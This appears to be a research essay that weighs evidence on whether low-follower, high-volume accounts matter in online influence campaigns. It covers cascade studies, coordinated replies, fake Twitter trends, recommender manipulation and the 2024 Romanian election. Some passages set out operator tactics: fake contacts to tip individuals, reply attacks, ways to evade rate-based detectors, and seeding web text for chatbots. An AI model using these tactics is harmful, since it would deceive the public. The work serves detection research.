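Watts and Dodds left influence over the web out of their 2007 study because they thought a blogger with a large following was more like a newspaper columnist than a trusted friend. In their 2009 chapter, they described blogging as something in between, because bloggers also talk with their readers. Applying the model to accounts on a platform therefore goes beyond what they tested, and the conclusions are deductions from the model's rules.

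"Easily influenced" describes how little it takes to persuade people who receive a message, not how often they post. So even if large cascades depend on ordinary people, and campaigns therefore depend on small accounts, it doesn't follow that a detector should look for small accounts that post a lot. The invented account with 40 followers and 300 reposts a day corresponds to the random starter in the model. It already supports the cause, for reasons outside the network, and if a program runs it, no contact can influence it.

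A low follower count also doesn't make an account easily influenced. In the basic model, links run both ways, so anyone who influences few people also listens to few, which makes them easy to tip. Following someone on X is one-way. *Impact of directionality and correlation on contagion* applies the threshold rule to one-way links and counts only the people someone listens to. By that rule, a celebrity with a million followers who listens to three accounts is easier to tip than a user with 40 followers who listens to 2,000.

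The model also leaves out how often people post. Each contact has either adopted or not, and counts once. Under the threshold rule, the invented account has the same influence whether it reposts a message once or 300 times, as long as its followers know its position. Like the two-step flow, this counts against the third premise, that frequent posting makes up for a small audience.

The SIR rule gives nearly the opposite answer. Suppose each repost is a separate encounter with a 1% chance of persuading a given follower. After 300 reposts, the chance that at least one has worked is 95%. This calculation assumes that the three-hundredth repost is as persuasive as the first, which is hard to believe, but it shows how much the premise depends on the rule. People may pass on a joke after seeing it once, so more posts mean more chances to be seen, but changing a political opinion probably takes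 more than one person's word.

Posting often could also help if the posts differ. Near the upper edge of the cascade window, one attempt in 1,000 may succeed, and nobody can tell in advance which. An operator who tries hundreds of different claims in different communities gets many chances at a rare success. This favors posting a lot of new material, but it gives amplifiers no special role.

The model better supports the second premise, that campaigns use many cheap accounts. Watts and Dodds pointed out that the case for recruiting influentials depends on what they cost. If an influential starts cascades only slightly larger than average but costs far more to recruit, an operator would do better with ordinary accounts. The operator may not need many of them, though, because one ordinary account can be enough to start a cascade inside the cascade window.

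### Many accounts around one person

Using many accounts makes more sense if they all connect to the same person. Under the threshold rule, each fake contact who supports the cause raises the share of that person's contacts who appear to have adopted it. The table shows the arithmetic for a threshold of 0.18. The last column assumes that none of the person's genuine contacts has adopted the cause.

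| Genuine contacts | Adopters needed among them, with no fake contacts | Fake contacts needed to tip her |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 2 |
| 10 | 2 | 3 |
| 20 | 4 | 5 |
| 50 | 9 | 11 |
| 200 | 36 | 44 |

The number of fakes is slightly higher because each one also adds to her total contacts. Someone with ten genuine contacts and three fake ones sees 3 of 13 in favour, or 23%.

In this model, a person's contacts are those who actually influence her, so three strangers who reply to her posts don't count. The operator would have to turn them into people whose views she takes into account, which is much the same work as building a patient persona, the strategy that follows from the two-step flow. Less work may be enough if people judge what is popular from a quick look at their feeds, but the model doesn't cover that.

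Watts and Dodds compared ten starters scattered at random with ten starters from one close-knit group, using a threshold of 0.15. In networks made up of groups, the close-knit starters set off cascades under a much wider range of conditions, including some in which a single starter could not. They concluded that targeting such groups might work better than targeting influential people. The choice of group may also matter. Annenberg School for Communication's *Study Finds Surprising Source of Social Influence* describes research by Centola and Douglas Guilbeault, who found that ideas challenging existing beliefs spread best from tight clusters at the edge of a network.

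An operator with enough accounts could also trigger big cascades outside the model's cascade window, which assumes that very few people adopt at the start. *Contagion on complex networks with persuasion* points out that if there are enough initiators, big cascades occur whatever the threshold. That could take an enormous number of accounts on a platform with hundreds of millions of users, but it might take only a few dozen in a small online community.

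In the Spanish data, most users joined after a sudden rise in the number of their contacts who were posting about the protests. Several accounts might therefore have more effect if they all spoke up on the same afternoon than if they did so at different times over a month.

Accounts that an operator used in this way could have very few followers, since each needs only the attention of the person or group it is meant to sway. They also wouldn't need to post often. Three accounts that each posted once a week could be enough to sway someone with ten genuine contacts, and a detector that looked for high posting rates would miss them. To find them, an analyst would have to notice that the same few people followed all three, or that the three tended to take up a cause at the same time.

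## What follower counts and posting rates say about spread

Watts and Dodds said evidence from real networks would have to show whether influentials matter. Twitter soon provided some, because researchers could see who followed whom and who posted what. In *Everyone's an Influencer* (2011), Bakshy, Hofman and colleagues, including Watts, found that a user's follower count helps predict how far their posts spread on average, but the number of tweets they have posted does not.

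### What happened to 74 million links

The team recorded 1.03 billion public tweets in the autumn of 2009 and kept those with links from bit.ly, a link shortener, which are easy to trace from one user to the next. A user who posted a link she had not received from anyone she followed counted as its seed. If one of her followers later posted the same link, the team credited her with influencing him, then applied the same rule to his followers, and so on. This gave 74 million cascades, started by 1.6 million users.

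Most of the links were never reposted. The average cascade had 1.14 people, including the person who first posted the link, which is about one repost for every seven links. A tiny fraction of the links collected thousands of reposts.

The method can count influence where there was none, because people who follow each other may post the same link out of a shared interest. It also misses everyone who read a page without posting it. Bakshy and colleagues add that persuading someone to pass on a link doesn't imply any effect on their political opinions.

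They then used the first month's data to predict the second month's cascades. Their model, a regression tree, splits users into groups by whichever characteristic most improves the predictions. The available characteristics were follower count, number of accounts followed, total tweets, joining date and several measures of past influence. The model used only follower count and past local influence, which is the average number of reposts that a user's links had received from her immediate followers.

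Users in the most successful group each had more than about 1,870 followers and had averaged at least 6.2 reposts from them. The model predicted 8.7 further posts for each of their links. For users with fewer than about 140 followers and almost no past reposts, it predicted 0.03 further posts per link, or one repost for every 35 links.

The account from the first section, which has 40 followers and reposts 300 times a day, would probably belong in that bottom group. If it posted 300 links of its own each day instead, they would get about nine reposts in total at the group's usual rate, assuming its followers didn't tire of it. A user in the top group gets roughly that many from one link.

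The model predicts the average spread of each link, so its result for total tweets doesn't rule out the third premise, that small accounts make up for their small audiences by posting often. A user who posts twice as many links with the same average spread still gets twice as many reposts. But there is no sign in the data that frequent posters get more reposts per link, and an account this small gets few reposts in total even if it posts often.

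The study also mostly leaves out what amplifiers do. When a user reposts a link from someone she follows, the study counts the repost as part of that person's cascade, not as the start of a new one.

### Why a fit of 0.98 falls to 0.34

Bakshy and colleagues measured the accuracy of their predictions with R², the share of the variation in outcomes that a model accounts for. A perfect model scores 1, and guessing the overall average for everyone scores 0. Their model scored 0.98 when they compared each group's predicted average with its actual average, but only 0.34 when they compared predictions with results for individual users.

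A model can predict the average reposts of groups accurately while predicting those of individuals poorly. For example, in one group of ten users, nine might get no reposts and one might get ten, for an average of one. In another group of ten, five might get none and five might get ten, for an average of five. A model that predicts one repost for everyone in the first group and five for everyone in the second gets both averages exactly right, so its R² for the groups is 1. But it is wrong about all twenty users, and its R² for individuals is only 0.19.

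Twitter in 2009 was more lopsided than this. Large cascades tended to come from users who had many followers and whose earlier posts had spread well, but they were so rare that most such users didn't start one either. Bakshy and colleagues advised marketers to divide their money among many people and rely on the average result. By the same reasoning, an operator would use many accounts, though not necessarily ones with few followers.

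More data improved predictions only somewhat. *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems* (Martin, Hofman and colleagues, 2016) studied 852 million tweets from February 2015. Fewer than 3% of the cascades drew ten or more reposts. A model using basic facts about each user, including followers and total tweets, reached an R² of about 0.2. Adding the user's past success raised it to 0.42, or 0.48 for the users the team knew most about. With facts about the content alone, R² stayed below 0.05. The researchers suspect that much of the remaining variation is luck. They had discarded tweets that a spam classifier scored highly, so their data may contain few campaign accounts.

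Hofman, Sharma and Watts, in *Prediction and explanation in social systems*, reanalysed the same tweets and showed that one simple model can look extremely accurate at predicting whether a post will pass some threshold of success, but mediocre at predicting how far it will spread. A vendor's claim to identify influential accounts accurately therefore means little until the vendor explains how it measured accuracy.

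### What a post costs

Bakshy and colleagues also asked whom a marketer should pay. They assumed that the cost of one sponsored tweet is

cost = acquisition cost + (followers × price per follower).

The acquisition cost covers finding a person and getting her to cooperate. They set the price per follower at one cent, based on news reports about paid tweets, and tried acquisition costs from $0 to $1,000. The table applies their formula to a user with 14 followers and a user with 100,000.

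| Acquisition cost | One post from the small user | One post from the large user | Small users for the price of one large user |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $0.14 | $1,000 | 7,143 |
| $100 | $100.14 | $1,100 | 11 |
| $1,000 | $1,000.14 | $2,000 | 2 |

When acquiring users was free, the least influential users, who had about 14 followers on average, were the best value. They delivered more than fifteen times as much influence per dollar as the most influential group. Even at an acquisition cost of $100, users with roughly average influence and connections were the best value. The most influential users became the best value only at about $1,000, when acquiring many less influential users had become too expensive.

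This may be weaker support than it looks for the second premise, that operators use many small accounts because accounts with real audiences are costly. The 14 followers in the model were already following somebody, whereas a new persona has no followers. AI makes each new persona nearly free, but the relevant cost is that of an account that a few real people pay attention to. AI may have reduced that cost much less than the cost of opening an account and filling in a profile.

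AI could also make followers cheaper to attract. In the formula, the best account size depends only on the ratio of the cost of acquiring an account to the cost per follower. If AI halves both, an operator gets twice as much for the same money but has no reason to switch to smaller accounts. Smaller accounts become a better choice if the cost of opening an account falls faster than the cost of winning followers. The advantage shifts to larger accounts if platforms make accounts harder to open, for example by checking phone numbers more strictly, while AI personas get better at attracting followers.

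The formula covers a single post, so it doesn't show how the price of an account is spread over many posts. An operator who buys an account for $100 and posts from it 1,000 times pays only ten cents per post for the account. Posting often therefore makes the most sense when accounts are expensive. When they cost almost nothing, making 300 posts from one account saves hardly any money compared with making one post from each of 300 accounts. Nearly free personas would thus support the second premise but remove one of the main reasons to believe the third.

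Bakshy and colleagues warned that their data were observational and could not establish causes. They called their conclusions hypotheses for experiments to test, and noted that material planted by marketers may spread differently from material users choose themselves. The same caution applies to influence campaigns. A woman with 14 followers may get occasional reposts because those followers are her friends, and an operator doesn't gain such friendships by matching her follower count.

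### Followers, reposts and robots

*Measuring User Influence in Twitter* (Cha, Haddadi and colleagues, 2010) ranked about 6 million active users by followers, by reposts received and by mentions received. Across all these users, the follower and repost rankings had a correlation of 0.55, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Much of that correlation came from the many users with few followers and no reposts. Among the 10% with the most followers, the correlation was 0.12, and among the top 1% it was 0.11.

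Comparing only popular users tends to lower such a correlation because their follower counts vary less, but the drop is large, and the correlation between reposts and mentions stayed above 0.6 in both groups. Follower count is thus a poor guide to which popular accounts get people to respond. It may now be a worse guide to audience as well. *Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok* (2026) points out that most TikTok views come from recommendations, so a post's reach is only loosely related to its author's follower count.

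Cha and colleagues concluded that a campaign would do much better to target the top influentials than to employ a massive number of unpopular users. They compared how many reposts people received and ignored what those people's help would cost. Bakshy and colleagues included cost and reached what sounds like the opposite conclusion. Their comparison is closer to the decision operators face, because operators have budgets.

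Cha and colleagues also tried ranking users by number of tweets, but abandoned this because robots ranked highest. *Impression Zombies* (2026) studied spam accounts on X, apparently created to earn a share of the platform's advertising revenue. Of those less than 500 days old, about 60% had posted more than 10,000 times, compared with 11% of general users' accounts of that age. A high posting rate can therefore help to find spam, but not to distinguish it from a political campaign.

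The most direct test of whether posting more makes up for having fewer followers comes from a Venezuelan protest that took place entirely on Twitter in December 2010. Morales, Borondo and colleagues (2014), in *Efficiency of Human Activity on Information Spreading on Twitter*, collected 421,602 messages from 77,706 participants. The number of reposts a user received had a correlation of 0.57 with their follower count and 0.17 with the number of messages they sent. Three quarters of the participants received no reposts, while 0.4% received half of the total.

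Posting more helped a little. Some users with moderate followings got a substantial number of reposts, but they had to send far more messages than the most followed users. Users with the fewest followers, who were the great majority, sent enormous numbers of messages and got a few reposts at most.

Morales and colleagues then simulated the protest to separate the two effects. Making everyone about equally active hardly changed the distribution of reposts. But when they evened out the follower network instead, no users got dozens or hundreds of reposts per message, which suggests that having followers mattered much more than posting often. Toya and colleagues similarly found that the later growth of a repeatedly reposted post on X depended on the reposting account's usual reach, not on the number of repeats.

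### Hidden influentials

Accounts with few followers can become important if other people often mention them. In *Broadcasters and Hidden Influentials in Online Protest Diffusion*, González-Bailón, Borge-Holthoefer and Moreno (2013) sorted users during the Spanish protests of May 2011 by two ratios. The first was the number of accounts a user followed divided by the number of followers they had. The second was the number of protest messages that mentioned the user divided by the number they sent.

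| Type | Followers | Protest messages | Users | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influentials | More than she follows | Receives more than she sends | 4,048 | 9% |
| Hidden influentials | Fewer than she follows | Receives more than she sends | 8,472 | 18% |
| Broadcasters | More than she follows | Sends more than she receives | 3,309 | 7% |
| Common users | Fewer than she follows | Sends more than she receives | 30,173 | 66% |

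Hidden influentials attracted more attention than expected from their position in the follower network. They included accounts that protesters had set up to promote the movement. Most of these accounts went from obscurity to prominence within days.

Hidden influentials outnumbered influentials by two to one, so an analyst who looked only at accounts with large followings would have missed many of the people at the centre of the conversation. But hidden influentials stood out for the messages they received. The invented account sends 300 messages a day and probably receives almost none, which makes it a common user if it follows more than 40 accounts. If it follows fewer than 40, it counts as a broadcaster, a type meant for users with large audiences, because the horizontal axis measures the ratio between followers and accounts followed, not the number of followers. For the same reason, a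 hidden influential could have 5,000 followers if she follows 6,000 people.

Baños, Borge-Holthoefer and Moreno (2013), in *The role of hidden influentials in the diffusion of online information cascades*, give a better idea of how large such accounts are. They studied a year of tweets about the Spanish movement and a second set about the country's November 2011 election. More than 95% of cascades never spread beyond the person who started them. In the largest cascades, the people who kept messages spreading typically had between 100 and 1,000 connections. Cascades often died when they reached a hub, which the researchers attributed to hubs posting rarely. The accounts that did most to spread messages were therefore middle-sized, with at least twice the invented account's 40 followers.

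Common users mattered mainly because there were so many of them. On average, influentials started the largest cascades, followed by broadcasters, but a few common users started cascades as large as any influential's. By the time the protests reached the streets, about ten times as many common users as influentials had posted about them, though there were more than seven times as many common users to begin with.

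González-Bailón and colleagues couldn't trace individual messages, so they counted all the followers of the person who started a cascade as part of it. If any of those followers posted about the protests within an hour of seeing such a post, their followers counted too, and so on. A user with 50,000 followers therefore starts a large cascade even if nobody responds to her. The advantage of influentials and broadcasters comes partly from this definition, which makes the occasional success of common users more impressive.

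### The outer layers of a protest

Barberá, Wang and colleagues (2015), in *The Critical Periphery in the Growth of Social Protests*, studied what people who barely took part contributed to the 2013 Gezi Park protests in Istanbul. They collected 30 million tweets from 2.9 million users and built a network of who reposted whom. They then divided the network into layers. They removed users with only one connection, and repeated this as removals left others with only one, until everyone remaining had at least two. The removed users formed the outermost layer. They did the same for users with two connections, then three, and so on, until they reached a small, densely connected core. Users who had tweeted from the park were most common in this core.

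Removing the five outermost layers cut the protest's total reach by slightly more than half, even though the people in those layers individually posted much less than the people in the core. The number of people removed explains much of this drop, because users in every layer had similar numbers of followers and the two outermost layers alone contained 53% of all users.

"Reach" here means the sum of all participants' follower counts, so a person who followed five participants was counted five times. Fewer distinct people could have seen the messages, and it is unclear how much of that smaller number depended on the outer layers. Barberá and colleagues defended the double counting by arguing that people are more likely to join a protest after hearing about it from several sources. By that reasoning, as with complex contagion generally, several accounts reaching the same audience would be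 more effective than one account repeating itself.

The team found a similar pattern in tweets about the Occupy and Indignados demonstrations of May 2012, where removing three outer layers cut reach by about half. The pattern did not appear in tweets about the Oscars or the US minimum wage, so it may not apply to ordinary political arguments, which many influence campaigns try to join.

The Gezi study supports the first premise, that campaigns need accounts to pass their messages on, better than any other study here. But the accounts that relayed messages at Gezi had ordinary audiences and low posting rates. An operator who imitated them would build many accounts with ordinary followings, each reposting the campaign's messages a few times and then returning to topics such as football or cooking. A detector that looked for high posting rates would miss all of them.

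### Importance and membership

The best reason in these data to watch small accounts is that they can be good value when they are cheap to acquire, and with enough of them, one will occasionally start something large. There is no comparable support for treating a high posting rate as a sign of importance. Posting rate did not improve predictions of how far links would spread, and it had only a weak relationship with reposts in Venezuela. During the Gezi protests, the people who accounted for half of the potential audience hardly posted.

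A detector only has to find campaign accounts, whether or not they have any effect. An operator who runs 500 accounts that each repost 300 times a day to almost nobody may be easy to catch because the method is crude. But an analyst who ranks flagged accounts by posting rate will put the most automated ones at the top, and may mistake them for the most harmful even though hardly anyone has seen their posts.

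These studies also lack the evidence that the detection proposal most needs. They mostly measure how users' own posts spread, or how large a group's combined audience is. None isolates what happens to somebody else's post when hundreds of accounts with few followers repost it, which is how an operator would use amplifiers.

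## What frequent posting by small accounts achieves

The study of repeated reposts on X by Toya and colleagues comes closest to testing amplifiers. It linked a post's later growth to the usual reach of the account repeating it, not to the number of repeats.

### Reposting the same post again

Toya and colleagues called an account a repeater if it reposted the same post at least three times, since a second repost could be an accident. They found 357,044 repeaters in a year of data ending in March 2026.

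If repeating works, a post that gets many repeats in its first few hours should go on to attract more people than a similar post that gets none. The researchers therefore paired posts that had early repeats with posts that nobody had repeated. The two posts in each pair started in the same month and at the same hour of the day, and grew along a similar curve to a similar size by the end of the early period. With an early period of three hours, the researchers found 7,666 pairs. They then compared how many different accounts had reacted to each post after seven days.

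The data did not include follower counts, so the team measured each repeater's reach by the median number of people who reacted to a post in the six hours after the account reposted it. The team used only posts that the account had reposted just once in the previous 30 days.

For the three-hour period, the ratio of a post's final size to that of its matched post was about 13% higher with twice the usual reach for the repeater (an elasticity of about +0.18) and about 12% lower with twice the number of repeats (an elasticity of about −0.18). When the repeater was in the bottom third for reach, the post typically ended up at 41% of the size of its matched post. In the top third, the two were nearly equal.

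Repeating a post probably does little to attract readers or drive them away. Accounts with little reach may simply repeat posts that are already failing. When Toya and colleagues compared repeated posts with posts that an account of similar reach had reposted only once, the difference almost disappeared.

The evidence on reach is weaker than that on repeats. The reach measure counts everyone who reacted after an account's repost, whether or not they saw the repost. An account with 40 followers would score highly if it only shared posts that were already going viral, so part of the +0.18 may reflect which posts an account chooses rather than how many people it can reach.

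The study also covers only cascades with at least 1,000 reactions, so it can't show whether repeats help a post that nobody has noticed. It found a suitable match for at most 7.2% of the repeated posts. It tests only one kind of frequent posting, in which the same post is repeated. The invented account from the first section, with 40 followers and 300 reposts a day, could be reposting 300 different posts once each, so that each is shown once to the same 40 people.

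Repeats inflated total reactions, which grew faster than the number of people reacting. An operator who reports total reactions to a client will make the campaign look more successful than it is.

### Who does the repeating

The 8,685 accounts that had each repeated at least 100 posts were 2.4% of the repeaters, but they accounted for 88% of all pairings of a repeater with a post it repeated. These habitual repeaters often repeated the same posts. Posts with at least three habitual repeaters, who made up at least half of the post's repeaters, were 9.5% of repeated posts but received 83% of the repeats.

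Very little of this activity was political. Although X had classified the posts in the data as Japanese, 98% of the repeats in this concentrated group boosted text written only in Chinese characters. Toya and colleagues sampled this text and judged it to be mostly commercial spam, such as adult content and offers of extreme investment returns.

By contrast, a single account did all the repeating for 81% of the 151,409 repeated political posts, typically three to nine times. Such an account could belong to an operator or to a party member who keeps reposting an appeal to vote. Searching this data for the most extreme repetition would mainly find advertisers.

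The timing of the concentrated repeating changed during the year. On 19.2% of newly targeted posts in April 2025, at least half of the accounts involved acted within a minute of one another more often than chance would explain. From October onwards, that share was between 3% and 5%. Meanwhile, the typical gap between one account's repeats lengthened from 18.9 hours towards 24. Most of the accounts that repeated within minutes of each other also appeared among those that repeated daily, so the same operation may have slowed down. Toya and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis because they did not track groups of accounts through the year.

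### Replying to people who have an audience

A small account can reach someone else's followers by replying to that person's posts. The reply appears under the original post, where anyone who opens the conversation may see it.

*The spread of low-credibility content by social bots* (Shao, Ciampaglia and colleagues, 2017) analyzes 13.6 million tweets that linked to 120 unreliable news sources between May 2016 and March 2017. It uses a program to score accounts by how automated they look. The accounts that looked most automated tended to mention or reply to users with more followers than other accounts did. One account mentioned Donald Trump in 19 tweets, each linking to the same false claim about illegal votes. Shao and colleagues suggest that operators hoped the person mentioned would share the link. However, most of the material from these sources spread through ordinary tweets and reposts,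 and only a small part through replies.

Pote, Elmas and colleagues (2025), in *Coordinated Reply Attacks in Influence Operations*, found that coordinated replies mainly targeted influential people and organisations, such as journalists, news media, politicians and state officials. They used Twitter's archives of 43 state-backed campaigns and counted a tweet as targeted if it had at least five direct replies from campaign accounts. The median target had 22,540 followers. A typical target had only one tweet targeted, and a typical targeted tweet received eight coordinated replies, usually within a few hours, but 54 tweets received more than 1,000 each.

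An attack of eight replies doesn't require any account to post 300 times a day. But most of the campaigns' replies weren't part of such attacks. The accounts spread 17.9 million replies over 15.3 million tweets, little more than one per tweet, and fewer than 1% of those tweets reached the threshold of five replies.

The third premise, that small accounts make up for their small audiences by posting often, is strongest when they reply to accounts with many more followers. Suppose the invented account stopped reposting and wrote 300 replies a day, each under a post by a different account with 22,540 followers. Those accounts would have a combined follower count of 6.8 million, and unlike repeated reposts, each reply could be seen by new people. If one follower in 10,000 opened the conversation and noticed the reply, the invented account's replies would be read 676 times a day, even though it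 has only 40 followers.

The one-in-10,000 figure is invented, and these studies have no figure that can replace it. Pote and colleagues could see who replied to whom, but not who read the replies. Platforms also choose the order of replies, and a reply near the bottom of a long conversation may have no readers.

AI makes this use of small accounts more practical, because a program can now write a relevant reply to every post. The "Mother-Child" network that Meta removed posted such replies under the campaign's own posts. Replying to a journalist's posts instead would take no more writing and would reach an audience the operator did not have to build.

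### Pushing a topic onto a trending list

Twitter's trending list showed popular topics to everyone in a country or region. An operator who got a slogan onto the list could therefore reach people with no connection to any campaign account.

*Ephemeral Astroturfing Attacks* (Elmas, Overdorf and colleagues, 2019) documents how operators in Turkey made keywords trend on Twitter. Many accounts controlled by one operator each posted a tweet at about the same time, containing the chosen keyword and random words such as "to organize milk frost deposit panel". They all deleted their tweets within minutes. Twitter's algorithm updated the trending list every five minutes without checking whether the tweets still existed, so the keyword trended with almost no tweets attached to it. The client could then post the first visible tweets about it.

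The team found more than 19,000 keywords promoted this way by at least 108,000 accounts. The attacks produced at least 47% of the daily top five trends in Turkey and at least 20% of the top ten worldwide. They were sold as a service to many kinds of client. Of 6,566 fake trends from 2019, only 802 promoted or attacked political parties and politicians, while 2,131 were illicit advertisements, mostly for betting sites. Another 1,219 asked the government for something, such as jobs for food engineers.

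The attacks did not depend on frequent posting, since each account posted the keyword only once per attack. The researchers enrolled a decoy account in the scheme that recruited the accounts, and the operators posted 563 tweets from it in six months, about three a day. Nearly half of a sample of 1,031 accounts contained intelligent, original tweets and conversations, and the team suspected that most of these belonged to real people whose accounts the operators had partly taken over. The operators needed thousands of accounts to act within the same few minutes, and they benefited if each account behaved normally the rest of the time.

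The effect of reaching the trending list is usually hard to measure, because the event that makes a topic trend also makes people tweet about it. Schlessinger, Garimella and colleagues, in *Effects of Algorithmic Trend Promotion* (2023), avoided this problem by studying fake trends, which no outside event had caused. They used 418 hashtags from the Turkish attacks and 75 from India, where volunteers for the governing party had copied prepared tweets from shared documents at an agreed time. They removed the campaigns' own tweets, then counted new tweets from people who did not follow anyone who had already used the hashtag.

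Trending raised the number of new tweets by 60% to 130% within five minutes, but the starting numbers were so low that this came to about one extra tweet a minute. The effect varied widely between hashtags, which is consistent with examples from Elmas and colleagues. A slogan for a candidate in Istanbul's 2019 election rerun began as a fake trend, and popular users then adopted it. An advertisement for a café also trended, but only the attackers' accounts ever tweeted about it.

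One tweet a minute is a small gain from hijacking thousands of accounts if the client wants tweets, but the exposure could be enough for an operator who wants people to know a slogan exists. Schlessinger and colleagues could not count the people who saw the hashtag without tweeting, who must have far outnumbered those who tweeted. They also found that the list brought the hashtag to parts of the network that the campaign would not otherwise have reached.

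### Feeding a ranking system

Most feeds now rank posts for each user by what the platform predicts will interest her, instead of depending on a list that everyone shares. This changes what a follower count means.

Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, describe the version of X's "For You" feed whose code the company released in 2023. For each request, the system gathered about 1,500 posts, roughly half of them from accounts the user did not follow. A model then estimated how likely she was to reply to each post, repost it, like it and so on. The score was

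S = Σ wₖpₖ,

where pₖ is the estimated probability of each kind of response and wₖ is its weight. A reply had a weight of 13.5, a repost 1.0 and a like 0.5. In August 2026, X published new weights that cut the figure for replies to 5.0. X's description of its 2026 system has the same basic design, and ranks posts from followed and unfollowed accounts together.

An account with 40 followers can therefore reach thousands of people if the model predicts that strangers will like its posts, or almost nobody if its own followers ignore them. On a feed like this, a low follower count is better evidence that few people have chosen to follow an account than that few people see its posts.

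The formula also limits what fake engagement can do. Its probabilities predict how one particular reader will respond, so 300 fake reposts raise a post's score only if the model treats a high repost count as a sign that this reader will respond. X's system looks up engagement counts for the posts it considers, but outsiders can't easily tell how the model uses them. Reposting a post and undoing it 300 times from one account should be even less useful, since the post ends up with only one repost from that account.

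Operators evidently think some of this works. Toya and colleagues cite a study of more than a billion deleted tweets that found coordinated networks repeatedly liking and unliking the same posts, which makes little sense unless the operators believed each new like had some effect.

Simulations suggest that the effect of coordinated promotion depends heavily on how a platform ranks content. In *CoSimRec*, Li, Shao and Lyu (2026) built small artificial platforms from public data on news, films and music, then added coordinated accounts that promoted chosen items. They measured the promoted items' share of ordinary users' recommendations and compared it with an identical run without the promotion. The promotion had no effect when the system recommended items at random, but when it recommended popular items, the promoted items' share rose by 47 percentage points on the music data and 14 on the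 film data.

These platforms had only 200 users and 1,000 items, and the coordinated accounts interacted with the promoted items 1,120 times. On a real platform, that number would be a tiny share of the millions of interactions. The size of the effect is therefore a poor guide to what would happen on X or TikTok, but the contrast between random and popularity-based ranking is still informative.

In a more realistic recommender, which learned from who had interacted with what, fake accounts had essentially no effect until they reached about 20% of the user base. The effect became noticeable only at 25%, when the promoted item's share rose by about 3.5 percentage points. Fake accounts that interacted only with the promoted item had almost no effect at any level. A plausible reason is that such a system recommends items liked by people with similar tastes, and an account with no other interactions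 doesn't resemble any real user. An amplifier that boosts only its operator's posts would have the same weakness, so it would have to behave more like a normal user to be useful.

Fake reactions may have more effect on new posts, which have few genuine reactions to outweigh. *LLM-Augmented Digital Twin for Policy Evaluation in Short-Video Platforms* (2026) simulates a platform where each new video must meet engagement targets before it is shown to a larger group, of perhaps 500. On such a platform, 30 fake reactions in the first few minutes could matter more than 3,000 a week later. But viewers also have to watch the video to the end, so a dull one has little chance however many accounts like it. Shao and colleagues found suspected bots especially active in the first seconds after an unreliable article appeared on Twitter. They thought this might help articles go viral, but a program that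 posts a website's links as soon as they appear would produce the same pattern.

The most prominent real case is Romania's presidential election of November 2024. Călin Georgescu, a far-right candidate few had expected to do well, won the first round, and the Constitutional Court then annulled the election. VIGINUM (2025), the French government agency that monitors foreign digital interference, warned users about the manipulation of recommendation systems. According to Romania Insider's *French institute VIGINUM releases report on digital interference in Romania's presidential elections*, the agency thought networks of accounts had raised Georgescu's visibility on TikTok by posting huge numbers of videos and comments with particular hashtags and keywords. It also described influencers who had taken disguised payments. According to declassified Romanian documents reported by the investigative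 outlet VSquare, there were more than 25,000 accounts.

DFRLab's *Rise of unknown Romanian presidential candidate* (2024) reports that Georgescu's own account uploaded 29% fewer videos in November than in October, while its followers increased by 2,541% and its shares by 1,146%. This is consistent with a campaign in which other accounts promoted him, but also with a candidate who became popular, since genuine supporters follow and share too. The paid influencers had real audiences, which makes it even harder to know what the small accounts contributed.

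### Making a view look common

Accounts can also influence readers without telling them anything new. Someone who sees twenty hostile comments under a politician's post may conclude that the politician is unpopular. In the threshold models described earlier, the commenters would count as additional contacts who appear to have adopted a view, provided the reader cares what they think.

Serbia's campaign, which had the most targets in Pote and colleagues' data, relied partly on comments. Its accounts praised President Aleksandar Vučić and flooded opponents' posts with negative comments to make it seem that the opposition had little support. One of the networks that promoted Georgescu relied more on comments than on videos, according to a description quoted by VSquare.

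EPDE (2026), a European network of election observers, found that 52% of the comments on a set of Romanian political TikTok content belonged to clusters of duplicates. It also reported that 53.1% of the 267,799 followers of the accounts behind that content had never posted a video. The duplicates are better evidence of fake accounts, because many real people use TikTok only to watch. But real people can also post duplicate comments when the comment is just a slogan or a heart.

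Apparent popularity can probably influence people. Li, Shao and Lyu cite experiments in which showing people what was already popular made those things more popular. But none of the studies of reply attacks or comment networks measured whether readers changed their view of public opinion or their own opinions.

If the tactic works, it depends much more on the number of accounts than on how often each one posts. Twenty comments look like the views of twenty people if each comes from a different account, but if one account posts them all, they look like one person with a grievance and may make the cause less attractive. An operator would therefore want each account to comment once or twice under a given post. An account could still have a high posting rate if it did this under hundreds of posts a day, but a reader would notice that only by opening its profile.

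### Publishing for machines

Some campaign material may not need human readers at first. Search engines and AI companies collect text from the web automatically, and a chatbot can then repeat a claim to people who have never heard of the site it came from. The usual example is the Pravda network, a large group of websites that republish pro-Russian material in many languages. Researchers have suspected it of trying to influence chatbots, since its sites publish far more than their human readership seems to justify.

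Posting often could plausibly make up for having few followers here, because a program that collects web pages doesn't need to follow an account to find its posts. But search engines rank sites partly by how many other sites link to them, and developers commonly remove duplicate text before training a model. Repeating one claim across the web should work best on obscure subjects, where a chatbot that searches for an answer finds little else. On a subject that thousands of established sources cover, a few hundred extra copies would have much more competition.

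This supports a version of the third premise, but it doesn't help the detection method much, because a website has no follower count and a search of social media accounts would not include it. If an operator used social media posts for the same purpose, the accounts could well post constantly without an audience, and an analyst could not tell from the lack of human response whether the operator was succeeding.

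### How much campaign accounts add to the spread

Campaign accounts can produce a large share of the posts about a topic without causing much of its spread. Shao and colleagues estimated that bots made up 6% of the accounts sharing links to unreliable sources but posted 31% of the tweets containing such links. Humans did most of the reposting, and reposted suspected bots about as often as they reposted each other. This is some evidence that bots can reach people, since people have to see a tweet to repost it.

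The team also tested which accounts mattered most to the repost network by removing accounts one at a time and measuring how many reposts and articles were left. Removing the most reposted accounts, which were unlikely to be bots, disrupted the network most. Removing the likeliest bots was the second most effective way to reduce the number of articles in circulation, ahead of removing the most active accounts. As in the earlier studies of follower counts and posting rates, an account's activity was a poor guide to its importance.

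The calculation assumes that everyone else would have behaved the same way if an account had not existed. But someone who reposted an article from a bot might otherwise have found it elsewhere. The calculation therefore probably overstates how much actually removing the accounts would achieve.

Di Marco, Cinelli and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior*, measured how close coordinated accounts came to their maximum possible influence. They took 4,116 Twitter cascades from the 2019 UK election and reconstructed who had probably reposted from whom. In each cascade, they counted the ordinary users who had reposted directly from a coordinated account. They then calculated the highest count possible if the same number of coordinated accounts had occupied the best positions. In larger cascades, the coordinated accounts typically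 reached about 10% of this maximum.

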